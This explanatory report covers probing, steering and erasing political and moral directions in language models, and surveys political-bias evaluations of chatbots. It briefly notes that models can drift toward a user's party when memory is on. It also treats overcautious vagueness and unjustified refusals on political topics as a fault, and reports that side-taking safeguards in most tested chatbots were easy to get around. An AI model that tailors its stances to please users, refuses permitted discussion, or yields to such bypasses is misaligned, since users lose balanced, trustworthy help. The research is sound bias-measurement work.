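As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. Researchers treat the list, h, as a point in 4,096-dimensional space. A direction in that space is another list of 4,096 numbers, u, with a vector length of 1. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results gives the dot product, h·u, which is h's score along that direction.

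To find the direction for a concept, a researcher needs labelled texts, such as statements for and against gun control. A common kind of probe then fits

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))),

where P is the estimated probability that a text belongs to the first group, and training adjusts w and b to match the labels. The weights w, rescaled to a length of 1, are the probe's direction. A simpler method subtracts the average hidden state of one group from the average of the other. The two methods can give quite different directions.

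A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may make no use of it. To find out, researchers change the hidden state while the model is generating an answer. Steering adds some amount α of a direction,

h′ = h + αu,

and erasure projects the direction out,

h′ = h − (h·u)u,

so that every text scores zero on u. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, report that steering with differences between averages shifted models' answers to the Political Compass Test in several languages.

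### What erasing a position does to a linked value

Suppose v is the direction for respecting human life and p is the direction for opposing legal abortion. Their cosine, c = v·p, is 0 if the directions are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. Erasing p turns v into v − cp, which has length √(1 − c²).

In two dimensions, v could be (1, 0) and p could be (0.8, 0.6), which gives a cosine c of 0.8. Erasing p subtracts 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) from v and leaves (0.36, −0.48), which has a length of 0.6. If the model's later layers learned to read the value along the original v, the signal they receive is even smaller, at 1 − c² = 0.36.

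The last column of the table shows how often a probe would correctly rank a text that expresses the value above one that doesn't, assuming the two kinds of text started two standard deviations apart and the noise is the same in every direction.

| Cosine | Length of the value direction left | Signal along the old direction | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 91% | 91% |
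| 0.8 | 60% | 36% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 31% | 10% | 67% |

The developer loses almost nothing at a cosine of 0.3, but at 0.8 the model will confuse many more cases, although the value is still detectable.

She could try to protect the value explicitly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a method called SPLINCE, which erases one concept while preserving the link between the hidden states and the label for another. In the two-dimensional example, keeping the value at full strength means stretching what remains by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Stretching would help later layers that depend on a signal of a certain size, but it stretches the noise equally, so it can't recover the accuracy lost in the last column.

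*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) reports similar damage in practice. It finds that erasing objects and styles noticeably degrades other concepts, even with a method that explicitly tries to preserve them. The paper attributes such failures particularly to concepts that are correlated with the target or not at right angles to it.

Whether a developer should worry therefore depends on how large the cosines are. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) measured the cosines between directions for six moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, and found an average of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for similar directions with no moral content. At 0.26, erasing one foundation leaves about 97 percent of another. If every pair had that cosine, erasing five foundations would still leave 91 percent of the sixth.

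The same study found that care and fairness, which liberals emphasise, did not form a separate group from loyalty, authority and purity. They might have done so if the model sorted moral concerns by politics. This is mildly encouraging, but the model is very small, and the study measured cosines between moral concerns, whereas a developer needs the cosine between a value and a position.

### What linear erasure guarantees

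Erasing one direction need not erase the concept, because other directions may carry the same information. *LEACE* (2023) sets out a method for removing everything that a linear predictor could use. In the usual notation, it replaces a hidden state x with

x′ = x − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (x − μ),

where μ is the average hidden state and Σ describes how the hidden states vary. Reading from right to left, the formula rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, picks out the part linked to the concept (P), undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. Among edits of this general form, it changes the hidden states as little as possible on average. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a simple form of steering for erasure does the same thing when the hidden states already have an average of zero and vary equally in all directions.

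If the label for each text is available when making the edit, the formula is simpler:

x′ = x − Σ_xz Σ_zz⁻¹ (z − E[z]).

Here z is the label, E[z] is its average, and the two Σ terms measure how strongly the hidden states vary with the label. When the label has only two values, such as Democrat and Republican, this shifts the two groups' hidden states until their averages are equal. No linear predictor of the label can then achieve a lower squared error than giving every text the same score.

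The guarantee covers only linear predictors. Suppose that after erasure, half of the Republican texts score −1 on some direction, half score +1, and every Democratic text scores 0. Both parties average zero, so a linear probe fitted in the usual way can't tell them apart, but squaring the scores separates them perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore also tests erased data with nonlinear predictors. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear too, so they may recover party information that a linear probe misses.

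Later layers may also work out the position again. If the direction for opposing abortion is erased at layer 18, layer 25 could still combine respect for human life with a scope judgement that this respect covers the fetus, and reach the same conclusion. This could happen even if the cosine at layer 18 were exactly zero. To prevent it, a developer would have to edit several layers or remove the scope judgement as well, and a model without that judgement might misunderstand much of what people say about pregnancy.

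### A partisan direction in Llama

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a political direction in the post-trained Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. Using 190,491 tweets that members of the US Congress posted between 2016 and 2023, Tam trained a probe at each layer to tell Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. Probes at the earliest layers did little better than chance, but from about layer 14 they separated the parties easily. At layer 18, the probe had an AUC of 0.935 on held-out tweets, meaning it scored a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 93.5 percent of the time.

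When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right only 64.4 percent of the time. Some tweets, such as a senator's "Happy Festivus" greeting, contain no politics. But the scores at layer 18 were so far apart that a single cut-off would probably classify more than 80 percent of the tweets correctly. The model therefore contains considerably more information about party than its answers show.

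A model can recognise a Republican tweet without having a Republican position, just as a political scientist can, and a chatbot that couldn't recognise one would struggle to describe a debate fairly. Steering gives stronger evidence that the probe's direction is tied to the model's positions. When Tam pushed the hidden state one way or the other along this direction, the model's conclusions about policies such as public health insurance often changed. Its answers to some questions with no explicit politics changed too, though not its answer about which car to buy. Asked what the American Dream means today, the model gave an answer about the mistreatment of Black Americans under one push and about liberty and national unity under the other. Almost everyone values liberty, so erasing this direction might also change how the model discusses a shared value.

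Erasing the direction gave mixed results. The model completed a sentence about Senator Bernie Sanders with a neutral biography, but its completion about public health insurance still sounded conservative, and its completion about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that the erasure may have fallen short because the model's lean is spread throughout its weights, because partisanship occupies more than one dimension, or because later layers restore what the edit removed.

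The choice of direction may also have contributed to the remaining lean. Tam erased the probe's direction. Unlike LEACE, this doesn't generally make the two parties' average hidden states equal. The line between those averages had an AUC of only 0.715, so it must differ considerably from the probe's direction. A new probe trained after the erasure might well have told the parties apart again. Running LEACE on the same tweets would show how much of the remaining lean comes from the choice of direction.

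### What post-training does to the direction

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to both the Instruct model and the base model Meta built it from. The base model often continued them in a partisan voice. It completed "Abortion access in America should be" with a claim that access is "a right, not a privilege". The Instruct model called abortion a complex topic and gave arguments for and against.

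The base model's scores along the probe's direction ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, and the Instruct model's ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, less than a quarter as wide. Tam concludes that alignment training, her term for this part of post-training, narrows the partisan signal without removing the structure behind it. She acknowledges an important limit to the comparison, which is that the probe was trained on the Instruct model, so a base model score of 1.253 doesn't necessarily mean that the text is Republican. A second probe trained on the base model would make the comparison much more informative.

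Tam used a sparse autoencoder to see what the direction consists of. This program learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries, called features, in a dictionary of directions. The dictionary had 32,768 features, and the autoencoder could use 64 of them at once. Tam read the 30 tweets that most strongly activated each of the most partisan features and found five features with recognisable political content. One of them, feature 12677, responded to advocacy about both abortion and guns, and 28 of its 30 tweets were Democratic.

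Supporters of abortion rights usually appeal to bodily autonomy and supporters of gun control to public safety, so a shared value is unlikely to explain why one feature responds to both positions. Party is the more obvious link. If models generally store these positions by party, removing them might do little damage to how a model values autonomy or safety. But a single feature is weak evidence, and this one is not very precise, since in the base model it also responded to sentences about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

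None of the five features was active in the Instruct model on any of the 84 sentences. Pushing the hidden state along two of them made the base model's answers more partisan, while the Instruct model's answers stayed balanced. Post-training seems to weaken the connection between the partisan structure and the output. Tam describes this as "severing the causal pathway", which is too strong, because pushing the same Instruct model along the whole partisan direction produced partisan text in the earlier experiments. Tam herself calls the resulting neutrality fragile.

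A probe can also pick up things that are not political. On average, the Instruct model's answers scored slightly on the Republican side, although their content was balanced. This was partly because of a feature for numbered lists, citations and formal phrasing, which Republicans happened to use more in these tweets. A developer who erased "Republican" from this model would also slightly reduce its tendency to use numbered lists.

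### Several political directions

A single left-right axis may be too crude. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, used four axes: economic equality against free markets, a global against a national outlook, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. They collected 970 news headlines and had GPT-4o write statements about each from both ends of an axis. They then looked for the corresponding directions in eight open models.

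In Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality and for authority had a cosine of 0.85 at layer 8 and −0.17 at layer 28. By the formula above, erasing one direction would leave 53 percent of the other at layer 8 and 99 percent at layer 28. A developer's choice of layer may therefore matter as much as which concepts she wants to separate.

These cosines come from a method that takes the main pattern of variation between paired statements as the direction, without training on the left and right labels. It classified new statements less accurately than a linear probe, and barely better than guessing in several of the eight models. The 0.85 could partly reflect some other difference between the statements.

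Hu and colleagues put guns and abortion on the same axis, with liberty as the left-wing end and authority as the right-wing end. This fits abortion fairly well, since supporters of legal abortion appeal to liberty, but it fits guns badly, because in the United States the people who appeal to liberty on guns are mostly on the right. A direction learned from both topics therefore mixes the value of liberty with the positions of the left. The researchers noticed a related problem in the model's hidden states, where statements in favour of free markets overlapped with statements in favour of civil liberty.

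Developers can best tell whether a probe has learned a value or a party by testing it on topics where the two don't match. For example, a direction that seems to represent liberty might actually represent the political left. An argument for gun ownership based on freedom should score near the liberty end if the direction represents liberty, and near the opposite end if it represents the left.

### Political neurons

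The experiments in the previous section showed that training on one political subject can move a model's positions on others. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the neurons responsible for this. A neuron is an individual unit inside a layer, with a single level of activity.

Researchers trained a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of a model for each of six topics, including one on crime and guns, and calculated how differently each neuron behaved in the two copies. Neurons with large differences on all six topics counted as general political neurons and made up about 4.35 percent of the model's neurons. Those with large differences on particular topics made up another 0.65 percent.

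The researchers checked that these neurons affect a model's stance by copying the neurons' activity from a right-leaning model into the original model while it was answering questions. Copying the activity of the general neurons moved the original model's answers to the right on every topic, while copying the activity of the neurons for one topic mainly moved its answers on that topic.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models on right-leaning answers about one topic while keeping the general neurons fixed. They measured how far the shift spread to the other five topics by the typical change in stance, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

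| Training topic | Ordinary training | General neurons fixed | Random neurons fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and guns | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of all six topics | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The researchers describe the reduction as about 20 percent. For this model, the average falls by 0.21 on their scale, about a third of the original spread. Fixing random neurons didn't help, so the choice of neurons matters. But about two thirds of the spread remained, and almost all of it remained with science, so most of the influence must depend on other parts of the model.

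The method separates positions on different topics from one another, not from values. Its design could help separate positions from values, though, because it marks a neuron only if the left-leaning and right-leaning copies use it differently. If both copies use some neurons equally when a question involves human life, the method does not mark them, and nobody has to label them as carrying a shared value. The method would fail for values that one side invokes much more often, such as bodily autonomy in arguments about abortion.

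### Interference between kinds of value

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) comes closest to showing that a model can keep one kind of evaluation when another is removed. It tests whether models distinguish a good deed from a good sentence and from an expensive object, and does not study politics.

Researchers wrote sentences about 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with progressively more grammatical errors. In another set, they left the grammar unchanged and added a cheap or expensive object in the background, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. The morality of an action was therefore unrelated to the grammar or the price. People easily judged morality separately from grammar, and their ratings of the two had a correlation of only 0.05.

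Many models had trouble separating grammar and price from morality, which should have been irrelevant to both. The table shows how closely their grammar and price ratings followed people's moral ratings of the same actions.

| Model | Grammar ratings | Price ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.73 |

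Qwen2.5 7B rated the grammar of a sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop −3.77 out of 10, although the sentence was grammatical. But its moral ratings agreed almost perfectly with people's and were unaffected by the spelling mistakes. The interference therefore ran mainly from morality to the other two. Cho and colleagues also found it in base models, so post-training isn't necessary for it. It was no stronger in smaller models, which suggests that limited capacity is not the cause.

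To repair the ratings, the researchers edited the direction for morality. Erasing it once did not work reliably, so they subtracted it twice,

h′ = h − 2(h·u)u,

which reverses a text's moral score instead of setting it to zero. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, this made the grammar ratings agree better with people's. The correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer.

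This shows that editing a direction that interferes with a judgement can improve that judgement. But the edit also damaged the model's moral judgement, lowering its correlation with people's ratings from 0.92 to 0.68 in the middle layers. Such damage would be acceptable if the edited direction were a contested position that the developer wanted to remove. It would not be acceptable if the edit reversed the position, and a model that leaned towards legal abortion might lean against it after the same edit. The price ratings could also have improved because a reversed error cancelled the original one, rather than because the model had begun to keep price and morality apart.

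### Why the developer needs labels

All of these methods start with someone's labels or categories, such as the party of a tweet's author or the moral quality of an action. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that a program cannot find the separate factors in its data by itself, which here would include a value and the position that often accompanies it, without built-in assumptions about both the models and the data. They also compared existing methods and found no apparent way to identify, without some supervision, the models that had separated the factors well.

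Suppose that people's concern for life and their position on abortion are independent and follow the same bell curve. A program could store them as two numbers, x and y, or as (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The second pair of numbers are also independent, follow the same bell curve and contain the same information, but each mixes the value with the position. Nothing in the data favours the first pair over the second. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about preferences has a similar structure.

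Labels solve this problem only if the value and the position vary independently in the labelled texts. If every text that respects bodily autonomy also supports legal abortion, a probe trained to detect one will also detect the other. To avoid this, a developer could write equal numbers of texts for each of the four combinations of value (respected or not) and position (supported or not), much as Cho and colleagues did with morality and grammar.

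| | Patients may refuse surgery | Doctors may overrule patients |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion should be legal | Supports both choices | Supports only the choice to end a pregnancy |
| Abortion should be illegal | Supports only the choice to refuse surgery | Supports neither choice |

She gets a direction for the value from the columns and one for the position from the rows. She has to define the value by an uncontested case such as surgery, because many people would say that banning abortion fails to respect autonomy. She would be taking a side if she labelled the bottom left texts as respectful of autonomy "in general". Like the probes, the labels require a judgement about the value's scope unless she restricts them to cases on which people agree.

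### Whether a value has survived the removal of a position

None of these studies shows that a model keeps a shared moral value after losing a contested position linked to it. Tam erased a partisan direction but did not test whether the model still gave weight to life, autonomy or safety. Hu and colleagues measured angles between political directions, and Zhang and colleagues reduced the influence of one political topic on others. Cho and colleagues preserved two kinds of evaluation while editing a third, but none of the three was a political position.

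The available measurements give some reason to think that values can be separated from positions. Directions for different moral concerns have low cosine similarity in one small model, at least some partisan features seem to follow party lines more than values, and political directions that overlap in early layers can separate later. A convincing demonstration would use texts like the four kinds in the table, erase the position at several layers, and confirm that nonlinear probes can no longer find it. The model should then treat uncontested cases about autonomy as before and show less political lean on abortion. The value direction should also work on ordinary writing. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a way to check this by scoring Reddit posts that people have labelled for moral content, without showing the model the labels.

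Removing all political information from a model could make it a worse chatbot. If it didn't know who supports legal abortion, or why, it could not explain the debate to a student or notice that a user's question is slanted. The developer wants to remove the model's tilt but keep its knowledge of both positions, and a probe trained on partisan text mainly finds the knowledge. To find the tilt, she would need to train the probe using the model's own choices as labels, such as cases where it picked one side when nothing else decided the matter.

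## Testing whether the values were kept and the positions left out

A developer has to test the finished model whether she filters the data, balances it or edits the model's activations. She should give it cases on which nearly everyone agrees, to see whether it recognises the shared values, and contested questions, to see whether it favours a side.

### A test with two halves

For the uncontested half, she could write 50 cases about each value and keep only those on which nearly everyone in each party gives the same verdict. The cases shouldn't be too easy, because any model will condemn murder for money. Better cases make the value slightly inconvenient to follow, as when a nurse could save ten minutes by injecting a patient without asking. She should also include agreed cases that involve a disputed topic, such as one in which a doctor lies to a pregnant woman about the risks of an abortion.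 A model that has learned to give vague answers whenever abortion comes up will fail these.

For the contested half, she could ask 40 questions about each topic and count the answers that favour each side or neither. The model's lean is

(answers for one side − answers for the other) / all answers.

The scorecard shows results for two invented models.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human life, correct out of 50 | 49 | 48 |
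| Bodily autonomy, correct out of 50 | 49 | 31 |
| Self-defence, correct out of 50 | 48 | 33 |
| Public safety, correct out of 50 | 49 | 47 |
| Abortion: legal, illegal, neither | 29, 3, 8 | 2, 2, 36 |
| Gun laws: stricter, looser, neither | 24, 6, 10 | 3, 2, 35 |

Model A has the values but also leans politically, by 0.65 on abortion and 0.45 on guns. Model B has almost no lean on either topic, but it gets about a third of the cases about autonomy and self-defence wrong. A developer who ran only the contested half of the test would choose Model B. She should also run both halves on the model from before her changes, to find out whether it ever recognised those values.

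Model B may have lost the values, or it may have learned to treat too many questions as matters of opinion. To find out, she could require it to answer yes or no to whether a patient may refuse a minor operation. If it answers correctly, it still has the value and needs training examples that show which questions to answer directly. If it doesn't, she may have filtered out text that it needed.

Most of the evaluations that companies, journalists and universities published in 2025 and 2026 test only for the contested political positions, not for the shared values. Their results also conflict for some of the same companies' models, largely because their questioning methods differ.

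### Forced choices and open questions

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, which has no neutral option. Ten of the studies used prompts meant to force a choice. When the researchers showed ten models the options without requiring a choice, neither version of GPT-4 ever picked one, and even the most compliant model failed to pick one about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the replies that didn't pick an option. Sixty-three argued for both sides, 22 for one side, and only six refused to answer.

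Small changes in wording also changed the model's answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the researchers asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when they asked for its "view". Across ten wordings, it gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements, and its overall score moved by more than the gap between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's scores on the same test.

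Röttger and colleagues argue that if a model takes a side only under pressure, researchers shouldn't draw conclusions about its values from the side it takes. This is a strong objection to using forced choices to predict what a chatbot will tell its users. It is a weaker objection to using them to find a political tilt, because a tilt shows when nothing else decides the answer. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the questionnaire as a consistent way to compare many models, and cites earlier evidence that models lean in the same direction on different questionnaires. The 2024 results partly support this. When the researchers varied the wording for two models, many individual answers changed, but both models stayed on the libertarian left every time.

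A developer can use this instability to test a model for a political tilt. Suppose she asks it to choose between legal and illegal abortion in 50 different wordings, half of them with the options in reverse order. If it chooses "legal" 46 times, it has a tilt. If it chooses "legal" 27 times, she has no good evidence of one, because random choices would often produce a similar split.

Open questions give a better picture of what users will read, since a model can set out both sides or say it doesn't know. But someone then has to judge whether the answer is slanted, and the length and type of answer can affect the result.

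### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) of The Washington Post put about 30 political questions to six models through their APIs, limited each answer to 30 words, and marked whether it contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning argument or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 percent. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the left-only share was 70 percent for DeepSeek, 43 percent for Claude, 40 percent for Grok, and 50 percent even for Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative.

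Schaul had each model answer every question five times and found the results fairly stable. OpenAI replied that it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic objected that the test didn't reflect how most people use Claude.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, published on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed the Post's restrictions one after another, including a system prompt (instructions that a model receives before the user's question). The table shows the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments.

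| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

A question counted as fringe unless at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule seems to have removed 11 of the 30 questions, including whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources.

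That question belongs in the uncontested half of a test if the post is right that most Republicans would also say no. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, and doing so counted towards its score of 93 percent. A test that always scores two-sided answers higher can therefore give its highest score to a model that treats a shared value as open to debate.

The replication also shows that an answer can present both sides and still favour one. On the remaining questions, GPT-5.5 gave arguments from both sides 81 percent of the time, but 73 percent of its answers still showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 30 percent of Claude's. Language models made by OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose models were being tested, did most of the scoring, though the author checked samples by hand. The Post was right to report that GPT-5.5 leans left, but the 80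 percent figure reflects 30-word answers more than ordinary conversations.

### Writing tasks in Swedish

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models before the Swedish election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of each prompt. This produced 148,302 responses, of which 146,350 were usable. Another language model gave each text a label from "only pro" to "only con", which they converted to a scale from +2 to −2. They have not finished checking the labels against human judgements.

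With neutral prompts, the GPT model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, more than any other model, even though OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the Post's test. The two tests used different versions of GPT, but this one also allowed up to 1,024 tokens instead of 30 words, which left far more room for a second side.

The neutral prompts may not be entirely neutral. The researchers' example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites support. No model mostly opposed any proposal, even leaving the European Union or NATO.

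Two proposals about legal gender help to separate this tendency to agree from a political lean. One would introduce a third legal gender, and the other would repeal the Gender Recognition Act. The proposals point in opposite political directions, but the five models other than Grok supported both on average, scoring +0.83 on the first and +0.79 on the second. Grok opposed the first (−0.46) and supported the second (+1.92).

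The average of the two scores roughly measures how readily a model supports whatever it is asked to write about, and it is almost the same for the five models (0.81) and Grok (0.73). Half the difference between the scores measures support for more liberal rules on legal gender, and it is 0.02 for the five models and −1.19 for Grok. The proposals aren't exact opposites, but the result fits the Post's test, in which Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights. A developer could apply this method more widely by including the reverse of every proposal.

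The study's comparison with political parties is less informative. All six models were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were not statistically significant. The distance measure also favours moderate parties. The researchers scored the parties' positions as 1 or 2 points for or against each proposal, so a model that wrote only balanced text would be closest to whichever party had the fewest strong opinions. The title of Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) is therefore somewhat too favourable, since some of that middle ground may consist of balanced text and opposing answers that cancel out.

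Danish researchers got a less reassuring result when they used a candidate test from the country's 2022 election. All of the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties when asked how to vote (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). Both results could be correct, because helping someone write a speech is a different task from matching a voter to a party.

### Answers that depend on the user

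The Post and the Swedish researchers tested models with no history of earlier conversations. But ChatGPT can remember what a user has said before and may adjust its answers to the user's politics. Princeton researchers recruited 160 American users in five states just before the November midterm elections for *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026). A browser extension asked ChatGPT political questions through the users' own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

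The researchers repeated each question because ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary. On a seven-point scale of partisan slant, a personalised and an unpersonalised answer differed by about 0.1 points more than two unpersonalised answers did. With memory on, answers also moved slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

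These preliminary results suggest a real but very small effect, much weaker than the one Timoneda found when his scripted users revealed their politics and pressed for an opinion. The effect may be weaker because the Princeton researchers didn't press for an opinion, or because they asked about elections and the government rather than abortion. A tester who averages over all users could miss it, since shifts towards Democrats and towards Republicans would cancel out. Comparing the answers that users on each side receive would avoid this problem.

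### Comparing opposite requests

A persuasive essay for gun control doesn't show that a model is biased if the user asked for one. The tester also needs to know how well the model argues against gun control. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares how a model handles both sides, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same type of request from opposing points of view.

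A version of Claude acts as the grader and checks whether the two answers show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent on this measure of even-handedness, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97 and Grok 4 at 96. GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66.

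Anthropic also checked its grader against other models. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 percent of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85 percent. But models can agree more than people do because they make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also describes at least one systematic disagreement between the graders, in which GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair where one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

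OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with five versions of each question instead of two, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics. A grader looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- stating political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than the other;
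- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. Of the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30 percent. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones, a difference that a test using only neutral questions would have missed.

OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show any political bias. This figure is hard to interpret because most answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 1,000 were political, 0.01 percent of all answers would be 10 percent of the political ones.

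One of the charged liberal questions in the test accuses conservatives of using family values as an excuse to take away women's bodily autonomy. A good answer would treat bodily autonomy as important without accepting the accusation. Checking for the five faults would catch a model that joined in the attack, but none of the faults specifically covers a model that calmly dismissed bodily autonomy as a partisan slogan. A developer could have the grader also check whether the answer takes the shared value in the question seriously as a reason.

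Paired prompts measure whether a model helps both sides equally, which is what most users need. But a model could write excellent essays for both sides and still pick the same side whenever it had to choose, so paired prompts don't show whether the model itself leans towards one side.

### Asking both sides to judge the answer

These tests rely on reporters, researchers or language models to decide what counts as balanced. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes asking the people who disagree. Under its standard, maximum equal approval, a chatbot should give the answer that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible. People can approve of an answer they don't prefer if it represents their view fairly among others.

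Suppose a developer has four possible answers to the question of whether abortion should be legal, with these invented approval rates.

| Answer | Supporters of legal abortion | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for legal access and mentions objections briefly | 85% | 25% |
| Says in one sentence that people disagree | 35% | 35% |
| Sets out both sides at length | 60% | 60% |
| Sets out both sides and adds medical evidence | 72% | 64% |

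The first answer is popular with only one side. The one-sentence answer is perfectly balanced, but hardly anybody likes it, so the third answer is better. The fourth is harder to judge because both sides prefer it to the third, but it breaks the rule that approval must be equal. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at the same time. By that description the fourth answer is best, because at least 64 percent of each side approve of it.

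The fourth answer seems better, since insisting on strict equality would leave both sides less satisfied. A survey might not detect the difference anyway. With 200 people on each side, the margin of error for the gap is about 9 points, so an 8-point gap could be due to chance.

This measure can also give some evidence of whether the values were kept. Most opponents of abortion would disapprove of an answer that ignored the life of the fetus, and most supporters would disapprove of one that ignored the woman's control over her body. To do well with both groups, a model has to present each value as a serious reason. But it could do this without giving either value any weight in its own choices, so the measure doesn't replace the uncontested cases.

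Stray acknowledges that somebody must decide which groups count as sides, and that a survey can probably handle only three to five groups. He adds that people on both sides of a bitter dispute tend to see even careful reporting as biased, so the best available answer might win approval from only 20 percent of each side. Evidence on how people judge chatbots is more encouraging. Researchers at the Stanford Graduate School of Business found that users saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. They also found that a small prompt change could make many of these models more neutral, and that more users trusted the result.

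### Rules for companies and government suppliers

Developers already train models to avoid taking sides. Claude's constitution has a general rule against unsolicited political opinions, and Anthropic also wants Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints when a user asks. Since early 2024, the company has also trained models on a set of character traits. One is to provide information or discuss different perspectives on topics including abortion rights and gun control without taking a side. Another is to answer so that nobody can tell whether the model is liberal or conservative.

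OpenAI bases its approach on "Seeking the Truth Together", a principle in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company summarises the principle as keeping ChatGPT objective by default, with the user in control. Under both companies' standards, a reticent model withholds its opinion but still discusses the subject. Both evaluations measure refusals, and OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal as a form of bias.

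The US government requires the language models it buys to be politically neutral. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told federal agencies to include two principles in new contracts. Models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. The rules don't apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow them there too. They expire after two years unless his office extends them. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own purchasing guidance on the principles in May.

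Agencies must ask suppliers for basic documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, and Vought gives pairs of political prompts as an example. If a supplier refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

The word "intentionally" matters because most of the leanings described in this report seem to come from training data rather than from a decision to favour one side. A supplier could honestly say that it had built in no partisan judgement and still deliver a model that consistently leans one way. The general demand for neutral tools might cover such a model, but the memorandum sets no limit on how far a model may lean and doesn't distinguish ideological judgements from shared values. A cautious supplier might therefore make its model hold back on both, and paired political prompts would not reveal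 the mistake.

### What reticence reveals about positions

A model that declines to take a side on abortion may still lean towards one, as the partisan structure inside Llama suggests. Some models can also be pushed into taking sides. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that safeguards against taking political sides were easy to get around in all seven chatbots tested except Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

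A prompt that gets around a model's safeguard may also push the model to one side, so the answer doesn't necessarily expose a hidden opinion. The tester should therefore use prompts that apply equal pressure in both directions. If the model gives in far more easily to users on one side, that is evidence of a tilt, whereas giving in equally easily to both sides reveals none.

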